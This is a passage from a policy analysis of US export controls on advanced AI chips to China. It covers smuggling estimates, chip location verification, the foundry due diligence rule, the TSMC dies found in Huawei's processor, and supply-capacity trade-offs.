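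HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 approvals, said the listing would have "ZERO effect". BIS hadn't applied the special foreign direct product rule it uses for some listed companies, so he argued that Megaspeed could still buy chips made abroad.

McGuire may have overstated this gap. BIS already treats foreign-made advanced AI chips as subject to the EAR worldwide, under a separate direct product rule. Since November 19, suppliers have also needed a license to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. On that reading, the listing changes BIS's starting point for Megaspeed from case-by-case review to refusal. The gap would matter more for foreign-made parts that only the special rule covers.

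### How many restricted chips are in China

Nobody has counted the diverted chips directly. Estimates differ in their methods and in what they include, so two figures that are far apart may not conflict.

SemiAnalysis published the largest estimate. On November 12, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Nanos and colleagues repeated the figure on December 4 and added an estimate from trade statistics.

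Epoch AI, a research institute, produced two other estimates. *Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports Epoch's range for the total smuggled by the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power. Juniewicz examined a single route in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

| Estimate | Method | What it counts | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
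| Patel and colleagues | SemiAnalysis's private model of where AI chips are made and sent | Restricted Nvidia chips in China, except those Nvidia designed for China | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues | Public trade statistics | Servers that appear from their price to contain AI chips | 2026 | At least about $11 billion |
| Epoch AI's total | A range weighted by chip performance | Smuggled Nvidia chips | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents |
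| Juniewicz | China's import records minus Malaysia's export records | Servers sent from Malaysia | 2024–25 | About $3 billion |
| The Information, cited by Grunewald | Two people who know Alice Huang | Chips she allegedly helped move into China | Not reported | About 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion |

The 1.5 gigawatts are hard to convert into a number of chips. Tom's Hardware estimates about 1.5 million to 2.1 million, which matches chips that use between 1,000 watts, such as Nvidia's B200, and 700 watts, such as the H100, if the rest of the server is ignored. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centers, 1.5 gigawatts would supply only about 1.1 million H100s, because each accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and network.

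That lower figure is within Epoch's range. But 1.5 million B200s, each with the TPP of about 2.3 H100s, would equal around 3.4 million H100s, twice Epoch's upper limit. Some of the difference could be real, because SemiAnalysis's figure includes most of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its model to subscribers and hasn't published the data behind this number, so outsiders can't tell which conversion is right.

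#### The trade statistics

In public trade data, China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. The gap alone doesn't prove that restricted chips were diverted, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. Any Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore widens the gap, even if no rule restricts it. China's 2026 figures could also include licensed H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

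Price is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues found that the servers coming from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. At $400,000 a server and eight chips per server, the $11 billion of servers would contain about 220,000 chips. Even if all of these were B200s, they would use 0.22 gigawatts, about a seventh of the 1.5 gigawatts claimed. Nanos and colleagues believe that most of the rest comes through other routes, the largest of which is reexports from the United States, but their evidence for this is private.

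China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's comparison of these records depends on importers in China having less reason to hide the servers from customs than exporters in Malaysia, because importing a server that the United States restricts doesn't normally break Chinese law. The records fit smuggling, though some of the gap could come from goods that Malaysia logged under another destination.

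Evidence that a Chinese AI model was trained on Blackwell chips doesn't prove that the chips were smuggled. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, says the published weights of several Chinese models carry traces of such training, according to Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). Even if he is right, the developers could have legally rented the chips remotely in Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

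Public evidence supports an estimate of at least a few hundred thousand smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis's higher figure is plausible, but it depends on data that only the firm and its customers can see. Even Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 is more than twice the number of licensed H200s that Nvidia appears to have delivered to Chinese buyers by October 2026.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could report its own location soon after someone moved it, long before investigators could reconstruct the sale. Advanced AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time between sending the number and getting the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and this signal has to go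 both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that responds over fiber to a landmark server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds is at most about 800 kilometers away. The nearest part of mainland China, the island province of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. Signals travel faster by radio than through fiber, so a careful verifier would leave a margin.

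A slow reply could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Johor on a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't locate a missing one.

Network delays also create an opening for cheating. The verifier has to accept the slowest replies that honest chips normally send, and someone with a chip in a banned place can use the difference to relay messages over a fast private line. If T is the slowest reply that the verifier accepts and T_min is the fastest honest reply, Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the distance that a relay can hide as:

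hidden distance = fiber speed × (T − T_min) / 2

Suppose replies from chips that really are near a landmark take between 2 and 12 milliseconds. The 10 milliseconds of slack would hide a relay of about 1,000 kilometers. That is safe enough in Singapore, but Bangkok is only about 800 kilometers from China's southern border. Landmarks near risky destinations would need steadier connections or stricter time limits, and stricter limits reject more chips that have not been diverted.

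Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package to cut this slack. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each data center. The chip would include the cell's identity in its encrypted reply, and the verifier would compare it with the carrier's record of where the chip was connected. In simulations, the slack was about 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G and 2.6 milliseconds on a low-delay version. By the formula, the low-delay version reduces the hidden distance from about 3,900 kilometers to 260. The simulations covered only one chip per cell and have not yet included the check against the carrier's records. The design needs new chips, so it can't help with those already sold.

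Delay measurement itself could be ready sooner. Avellar and Grunewald say a rudimentary version already works on the H100 and that companies could put the method into use in about a year. It covers only chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it would miss chips in a warehouse, like those Nvidia says it found at Megaspeed's sites. It also can't identify who is renting a chip.

Measuring what a chip is used for is much further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, cites an estimate that on-chip counters of computing work would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough data centers. Software that recognizes AI training from power and network use has reached 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their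 work.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built technology to estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Reuters reports that Nvidia offers it to customers as a software option.

Someone who diverts chips is unlikely to choose the optional software. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs it, so the operator can also disable or remove it. The software could still help an honest cloud company notice stolen machines. If almost every customer used it, the few whose machines didn't report would also stand out, but voluntary software is unlikely to spread that far.

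The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips, using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That wording permits delay measurement without requiring it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law by early December. Reuters reported in late November that Congress might add it to the annual defense bill, which was expected to pass in December. Nvidia opposes mandatory location checks and mandatory reporting of diversion.

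#### Privacy, tampering and cost

Foreign buyers may not want hardware that reports to an American company or agency. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible backdoors in its chips, and buyers in friendly countries may have similar worries. Supporters can reply that the chip sends only a signature and the landmark records only a time, so no customer's data or models need to leave the building. That reply is weaker for designs that can also switch a chip off. In Rajaraman and colleagues' system, a chip gets a short "lease" each time it passes a check and stops computing if the lease runs out. A government or hacker that controlled the leases could shut down a hospital's servers. Buyers would have to rely on a promise not to do so, just as exporters rely on buyers' promises about how chips will be used.

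Critics also argue that a determined state could break the system by tampering with the chips or taking over a landmark. Ansari thinks the system shouldn't have to resist every attack and compares it with nuclear inspections, which aim to make tampering visible. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a method is useful if it makes evasion more expensive. This argument is convincing for a trading company moving a few hundred servers, which would need a fast relay and technical staff as well as a freight forwarder. It is less convincing for a Chinese company with government help and tens of thousands of chips.

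The technical cost is small. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The higher annual figure is the price of about 460 H200s. These estimates exclude the cost of investigating failures, which could be larger. If honest chips fail one check in a thousand, a single round of checks on two million chips produces about 2,000 false alarms. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag a chip only after nine failures in a thousand rounds, which removes nearly all false alarms if failures are independent. But a power cut or a broken cable makes thousands of chips fail together, and BIS would still have to find out whether each data center that stopped responding had lost its connection or its chips.

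## Concentrated manufacturing as a place to enforce

BIS would have far fewer places to check if it enforced export controls at chip factories instead of data centers. A handful of manufacturers make nearly all advanced AI chips. Directories list more than 10,000 data centers worldwide, though most hold no advanced AI chips. Dozens of server makers and an unknown number of resellers supply these data centers.

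### Market shares at each stage

| Stage | Main companies | Largest share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Nvidia, over 60% of AI computing power |
| Fabrication, all foundries | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | TSMC, about 71% of revenue |
| Fabrication, most advanced processes | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC, about 90% |
| Packaging of processors with HBM | TSMC, with some work at ASE and Amkor | TSMC, most of it, but no agreed figure |
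| HBM | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | SK Hynix, about 62% of shipments |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | ASML, 100% |

The design figure is Epoch AI's estimate from early 2026. The 71% is TrendForce's figure for the third quarter of 2025. It understates TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing because it includes older chips for cars and appliances. The 90% is a common industry estimate. The HBM share is Counterpoint Research's figure for the second quarter of 2025, and Samsung has since regained some market share. ASML is the only maker of machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it sold 44 of them in 2024.

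Google and Amazon now design many of their own chips, so chip design is less concentrated than it was. This matters little for enforcement, because they mostly use the same foundry as Nvidia, TSMC. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield.

Downstream of manufacturing, outsiders know roughly how many chips exist but much less about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch's survey of large data centers accounted for only 15% of the chips, about 3 million, though it looked only for sites big enough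 to confirm from public sources.

### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The United States has no general authority over what a Taiwanese company sells to a Chinese one. The foreign direct product rule instead ties US controls to how a company makes its goods. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that such rules can cover a product with no American content.

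Whether the version for advanced computing covers a chip depends on three things:

1. **Production.** The chip must be the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or come from a factory in which an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. A foundry meets this test if it uses, for example, the etching machines of the American company Lam Research. Every leading foundry uses American tools.
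2. **Performance.** The chip must fall under ECCN 3A090, or be a computer or similar product that contains one.
3. **Destination.** In October 2022 the rule covered shipments to China. BIS later extended it to the whole world, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that scope.

A chip that meets all three tests is subject to the EAR, and the buyer and destination determine whether the seller needs a license. If a Shanghai company designs a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs a license to deliver it, even though no American took part in the design or the sale. According to National Law Review (2026), a covered chip stays under US control even after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

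The rule also formally covers chips that SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes in Shanghai with American tools, but BIS can't do much if SMIC delivers them to a local customer. The rule works in Taiwan because TSMC has a great deal to lose by breaking it, though to comply, TSMC also has to know what the chip can do.

### The dies that reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC informed the US Commerce Department.

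Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business with Huawei and had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it.

BIS then sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, according to Reuters, and from November 11 TSMC suspended deliveries of certain AI chips made with its 7-nanometer or more advanced processes to Chinese customers. The suspension came about a month after the discovery, whereas BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after visiting it. In January 2025 BIS also listed Sophgo, in a batch of 14 entities in China and two in Singapore.

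#### How many dies Huawei received

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at almost 3 million, and SemiAnalysis later used 2.9 million. The three figures may be based on much of the same evidence, and TSMC hasn't confirmed any of them.

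Huawei's later chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, so 2 million to 2.9 million dies would make 1 million to 1.45 million chips, minus any lost in packaging. Analysts commonly put the 910C's TPP at about 12,000, three-quarters of the H200's. Measured by TPP, the dies equal roughly 760,000 to 1.1 million H200s, while Nvidia appears to have delivered only 90,000 to 120,000 licensed H200s to China by October 2026. This comparison overstates Huawei's computing power, because its chips and software do less useful work per unit of TPP. Even so, orders from one little-known designer probably gave China several times as much computing power as all the licensed sales so far.

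Reuters reported in April 2025 that the US government could fine TSMC $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was cooperating with the Commerce Department and had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

#### Why a foundry can miss a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security described several ways this can happen in its January 2025 rules for foundries. The customer tells the foundry how fast the chip is, and the contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file. Even with the file, the foundry's engineers may struggle to work out the speed.

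A customer can also order bare dies and pay another company to package them. In 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But a bare die has no HBM when it leaves the foundry, and BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the limits.

### The foundry due diligence rule

Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, is a data center chip under 3A090.a. Foundries and packaging and testing firms (OSATs) must treat the chip as controlled unless they can rebut the presumption. BIS chose this test because a foundry always knows which process it used.

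The original rule gave foundries and OSATs three ways to rebut the presumption:

- **The designer has BIS's trust.** BIS named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Others could count as "authorized" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or one of many partner countries, had no Chinese parent, and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.
- **The foundry packages the chip itself**, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
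- **An approved OSAT packages the chip** and makes the same attestation. The list has 24 companies, including Amkor and ASE. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are also on it.

Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) matter for enforcement because they see the finished product. A foundry that sells a customer 25-billion-transistor dies can't tell whether the customer will use them singly or put four in one package, but the OSAT that packages them can.

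Nobody counts the transistors individually. BIS multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter, and adds up the dies in the package:

approximate transistor count = sum over all dies of (transistor density × die area)

TSMC's first 7-nanometer process fits about 91 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimeters. Huawei's die is much larger, so under this rule TSMC would have needed a license to deliver it to Sophgo, whatever Sophgo said about its speed.

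For each authorized designer, the foundry must send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name, the products and quantities it bought, and a vetting form. The form covers warning signs such as a freight forwarder as the final destination, or a party that seems to be overpaying. Authorized status is temporary. BIS extended the application deadline in April, and a designer that applies for approval on the last day, December 31, 2026, would stay authorized until about June 29, 2027.

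CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two January 2025 rules as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to control finished chips worldwide, and the foundry rule was meant to catch disguised chips at the factory. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so for almost two years foundries faced stricter rules while controls on where finished chips could go changed little.

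### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the routes

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the two transistor-count routes for some designers. According to National Law Review, both routes are closed if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. BIS said it wanted "critical oversight" of companies from these places that use advanced factories in third countries.

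| Designer | Ways to rebut before November 19, 2026 | Ways to rebut now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, such as Nvidia | Approved status | The same |
| Taiwanese or German, not yet approved | Authorized status or transistor count | The same, until authorized status runs out |
| Singaporean or Vietnamese, not approved | Transistor count | None until BIS approves the designer |
| Chinese | Transistor count | None |

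Chinese companies are in the worst position because, unlike a Singaporean startup, they can't apply for approved status. BIS doesn't accept applications from companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

A second change applies to chips that really are advanced AI chips. According to National Law Review, shipping one anywhere in the world now requires a license if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. If a Vietnamese startup has TSMC make such a chip for a customer in Germany, TSMC needs a license to ship it, even though the customer could buy H200s without one.

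#### Phones, cars and old processes

The processes that BIS covers have been in commercial use for about ten years. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, reports that manufacturers use them for phones, smart cars and high-speed optical communications. Before November, a Chinese designer could usually have a chip made with these processes if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The designer can still ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, and a foundry can make the chip as before if BIS finds it isn't controlled. A new product without a classification has to wait for a license or move to a factory in mainland China.

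Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes the rule as extending US controls to all of these chips. BIS had already applied the presumption to them in January 2025, but it was easy to rebut for most ordinary chips.

The old transistor test was a sensible filter at 16 nanometers. TSMC's 16-nanometer process fits about 29 million transistors per square millimeter, and standard equipment can print a die of at most 858 square millimeters, so a single die can hold at most about 25 billion. Nvidia's V100, a very large 2017 data center chip made with a refinement of that process, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, well outside 3A090.a. A Chinese phone or car chip of the same generation is even less likely to be a disguised AI chip.

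Four V100s in one package would have a TPP of about 8,000, so BIS could reply that someone might combine several dies. But a trustworthy packager could rule this out, and BIS had vetted the packagers on its list. A narrower rule could have kept the transistor route for single dies from approved packagers. The broad rule makes sense mainly if BIS doubts the attestations or wants to see every advanced chip that a Chinese company designs.

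Foundries have reacted cautiously. Nikkei Asia reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that TSMC held shipments for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers, and a source expected the rule to hurt startups in many Asian countries. 经济观察报 mentions market talk that TSMC had paused all affected orders from mainland customers without a license, and that Samsung had told some Chinese customers to expect the same. TSMC hadn't answered the newspaper's questions. 이 (2026) reported fears that losing the "approved OSAT" route would cost Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers business (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*).

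Investors took the news badly. Shares in the Chinese AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% on November 19, and Biren's fell almost 25% on November 25, according to the Economic Observer. China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures.

### What a few factories make possible

The foundry rule openly relies on concentrated manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make these chips, and those few serve many more designers and OSATs. When BIS wanted to stop a whole class of Chinese orders in November 2024, it relied mostly on one letter to one company.

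A foundry also records how many chips it makes. At about sixty H200 processors per wafer, the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China would take about 15,000 wafers, even with no defects. Every H200 needs six stacks of HBM, so an inspector could compare TSMC's wafer records with the packager's output and the HBM makers' deliveries. These records would be harder for a smuggler to falsify than an end-use statement, because the different companies' figures would have to agree.

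Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. Their proposal is meant for an international agreement on dangerous AI, with far more intrusive checks than export controls involve. Their main argument is that tracking from the factory follows each chip, however few the buyer wants. Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, which matter more as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

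In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He also thinks that tracking new chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold, and that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. He doesn't expect a new manufacturing method to make today's giant factories unnecessary soon, since such methods have historically taken decades to mature.

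BIS does much less than either paper suggests. Foundries file quarterly reports only on "authorized" designers, so the reports leave out Nvidia and AMD, which are in the separate "approved" category and sell most of the chips in dispute. BIS can ask for their sales records in an investigation, as it did with Nvidia over Megaspeed, but foundries don't regularly report how many chips they make for either company.

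### After the first sale

The foundry rule is designed to catch false descriptions of chips. It doesn't help when everyone describes the chip correctly and a later buyer diverts it. Nvidia is an approved designer and TSMC made its chips lawfully, yet prosecutors say Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips went to China. TSMC delivers to Nvidia or its manufacturing partners and may never learn who ends up with the server.

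Counting chips at the factory would still help, because it would give investigators a total to check against. If Nvidia and each reseller had to report who received each chip, by serial number, a missing chip would at least have a last known owner. But someone would have to visit that owner or check the chip's location by signal delay, and the tracking wouldn't cover the millions of chips already in use.

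### Relying on allied governments

US law covers TSMC's output, but American officials can't enter a Taiwanese factory without Taiwan's permission, and they can't seize records or arrest anyone there. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes.

Four governments matter most:

- **Taiwan** hosts most of the advanced fabrication and packaging. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list, so Taiwanese companies now need their own government's permission to supply them.
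- **The Netherlands** has never licensed an EUV machine for China, which is a large part of why Chinese foundries struggle to make advanced chips in volume.
- **Japan** makes many of the other tools and materials, and in 2023 it put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under control.
- **South Korea** is home to SK Hynix and Samsung. The United States restricted their HBM sales to China through its own direct product rule, not a Korean one.

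When BIS extended its rules on foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption rewards governments that write their own controls, which local courts will enforce. If the Dutch government had adopted the pipeline embargo in 1982, a Dutch court couldn't have ordered Sensor to deliver its geophones.

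Pressure on allies can also weaken the concentration that the controls depend on. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China and need American tools to run them. In 2025 Washington replaced their standing authorization with annual licenses. *Chips War update*, a newsletter by kdwalmsley that relays a Reuters report, describes the two companies evaluating equipment from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, as a hedge against tighter controls. If they bought it, the United States would lose some of its hold over those factories, and a Chinese competitor would gain experienced customers.

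### Relying on a few companies' judgment

Enforcing controls at the factory also depends on how a few companies interpret the rules and what they stand to gain. TSMC accepted Sophgo's orders for a die that a private laboratory later found in a Huawei product. TSMC stood to profit from the orders and, under the rules at the time, had limited means of checking Sophgo's claims. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can also attest to the transistor counts of chips they package themselves, so the company vouching for an order also earns money from it.

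A foundry can just as easily make the opposite mistake and hold back harmless chips. Shipping a controlled chip risks a huge fine, while holding back a harmless car chip loses a small order. TSMC's pause in November and Nvidia's halt in Southeast Asia both look like companies choosing the safer error. When there is only one supplier, its refusal stops a customer almost as effectively as a legal ban, and the customer can't appeal to BIS because BIS hasn't refused anything.

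### Exposure to a Taiwan crisis

The concentration that helps BIS is also a serious economic risk. China claims Taiwan and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over the island would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, with much of that due to the loss of Taiwanese chips. A blockade could stop deliveries without damaging any factories. A conflict would also weaken enforcement, because BIS's most useful checkpoint would be in the middle of it. American companies would lose their supply of new chips, while SMIC could keep producing in China.

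TSMC is building factories in Arizona as part of a planned $165 billion investment. These factories have only partly reduced the risk so far, because most AI chips still need packaging in Taiwan.

Spreading production out makes tracking harder, as Barnett warns, but where the factories are matters more than how many there are. An inspector could cover ten plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany almost as easily as five in Taiwan, as long as the host governments cooperate. New plants in countries that refuse inspections would weaken enforcement much more, and China has the strongest reason to build them.

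## Scarce capacity and where blocked orders go

When factories have no spare capacity, a BIS decision on a Chinese order also changes how many chips everyone else gets. Suppose TSMC can package a million chips this quarter and buyers want 1.3 million. If BIS approves 100,000 for China, the other buyers share 900,000 instead of the full million. Nvidia sells a million chips either way, so a refusal costs it very little. Something similar happened with the A800 and H800 orders in 2023.

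If buyers want only 900,000 chips, including the 100,000 for China, blocking the Chinese order cuts production to 800,000. Nvidia loses the sales, and no other buyer gains because the others were already getting everything they had ordered. Blocked H20 orders were hard to redirect even in a tight market, since few customers outside China wanted that chip.

When an order is refused, the chips go to the next buyer in the queue, which may be an American company such as Microsoft or a Malaysian cloud company that rents its chips to ByteDance. Until November 2026, such a cloud company could legally supply China with much of the computing power that the refused order would have provided.

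### Which input runs out first

An H200 needs a processor from an advanced wafer, six stacks of HBM, and a place on a packaging line. TSMC calls its packaging process for these chips CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The scarcest of the three inputs limits how many chips can be finished.

In 2025, packaging and memory were the scarce inputs for AI chips. According to Epoch AI figures cited in The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only 12% of its advanced processor output. A foundry could have made more AI processors by taking wafers from phone chips, but there was no similar reserve of packaging or memory. Epoch AI cautions that it infers the number of chips from revenue and estimated prices, so any error in the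 chip counts affects all of these percentages.

The reserve of processor wafers has since shrunk. In July 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described both TSMC's most advanced processes and its CoWoS lines as short of capacity. TSMC is adding another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan but doesn't expect volume production there until the first half of 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's account of TSMC's October earnings call (*台积电法说会*, 2026).

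Packaging capacity is growing faster. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. TSMC is reportedly considering the price increase, which suggests that demand is keeping up. Testing is slowing output, because a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as an H100 or H200, and the newer Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

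The memory shortage will probably take longest to fix. At a September 2026 industry conference, the Google engineer David Patterson named memory as the main bottleneck and said that a new factory takes years to build. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, expected 2027 to be worse and said that memory prices had risen five to seven times, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI基礎設施峰會記憶體荒成焦點 HBF、HBC新技術受矚*. Both men were talking about memory in general, but HBM makers also produce ordinary memory, largely in the same factories, so a shortage of one raises the price of the other. Nvidia's latest increase in purchase commitments, mostly for memory, also suggests that the shortage will last.

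One condition of the January 2026 rule on H200 sales protects "global foundry capacity", which on a natural reading doesn't include the memory makers' factories. Another condition, that exports must not delay US orders, could cover memory indirectly, but BIS would have to show that a Blackwell shipment was late because Nvidia had put HBM into H200s for China.

### What 100,000 H200s displace

Analysts commonly estimate that one CoWoS wafer yields about 29 H200s or about 16 of the larger Blackwell chips, which gives a rough measure of the trade-off in packaging capacity. This comparison uses the B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, because Blackwell still makes up most of Nvidia's chip sales and Rubin only began shipping in August 2026.

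Packaging 100,000 H200s takes 100,000 / 29, or about 3,450 wafers. The same wafers could hold about 55,000 B300s.

| | H200 | B300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips per packaging wafer | 29 | 16 |
| Chips from about 3,450 wafers | 100,000 | 55,000 |
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | About 56,000 |
| Total TPP | 1.6 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Total memory bandwidth | 480,000 TB/s | 440,000 TB/s |

Each H200 sold to China uses wafer capacity that could have made about half a B300 for other buyers, and that half would have had almost twice the H200's total processing performance (TPP). If the wafers would otherwise have gone to B300s for American buyers, the US loses more computing power from the sale than China gains.

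The advantage depends on the work. The B300 gets its high TPP from calculations on 4-bit numbers, which the H200 can't speed up in the same way. On 8-bit numbers, a B300 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, and the advantage of the 55,000 B300s over the 100,000 H200s falls to about 25%. For tasks limited by memory speed, such as much of the work in running a finished model, the H200s would be slightly better.

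The amounts are also small next to TSMC's output. At 106,000 wafers a month, 3,450 wafers is about one day's production. Packaging all 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would take about nine days, though some of those were AMD chips, which take more space. Either would make little difference to a company waiting nine months for its order.

#### When the arithmetic fails

The example assumes that TSMC has yet to package the H200s. Nvidia already had about 700,000 in stock at the end of 2025, and selling one of those to China uses no packaging capacity. If BIS refused the sale, an American buyer could get that H200, but the refusal would not let TSMC package any more B300s. Licensed deliveries so far seem to total only 90,000 to 120,000, so they could all have come from stock.

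It also assumes that TSMC can use the same line for both chips. The H200 uses CoWoS-S, which puts the whole package on one sheet of silicon. Blackwell mostly uses CoWoS-L, which connects the chips through small silicon bridges and allows larger packages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* notes that SPIL, a subsidiary of ASE, also has the equipment to package H200s. Packaging H200s on SPIL's line would probably not delay any Blackwell chips, at least until someone converted the line to CoWoS-L.

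If memory is the limit, fewer B300s can be made. An H200 contains 144 gigabytes of HBM, of which 141 are usable, and a B300 contains 288. The memory in 100,000 H200s is therefore enough for 50,000 B300s, with a total TPP of 2.8 billion, and packaging space for another 5,000 would go unused. This works only if the memory maker switches before it builds the stacks, because the B300 uses taller ones.

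As part of the supply certification, BIS could ask applicants how many packaging wafers and memory stacks their chips use. Outsiders can attempt a similar check by converting chip sales into wafers and memory to see how much of the world's supply they take. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists the H200 condition among the uses for its data.

### Putting American buyers first

If capacity is fixed, Congress can protect American buyers by giving them priority. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks championed in 2025, would have required sellers to offer advanced chips to US customers before sending them to China and other countries of concern. The milder January 2026 rule requires sellers to certify that their exports won't delay US orders.

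Supporters of a right of first refusal argue that a seller can't be trusted to decide whose order is late. Nvidia has a reason to keep its Chinese customers even when Americans are waiting, because it wants them to go on using its software. The right would let the American buyer object before the chips leave.

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill was meant to solve a problem that didn't exist. The first claim is hard to accept in a sold-out market, where a Chinese order for newly made chips uses capacity that some other customer wants. It is easier to accept for H200s in stock, which most large American buyers no longer wanted.

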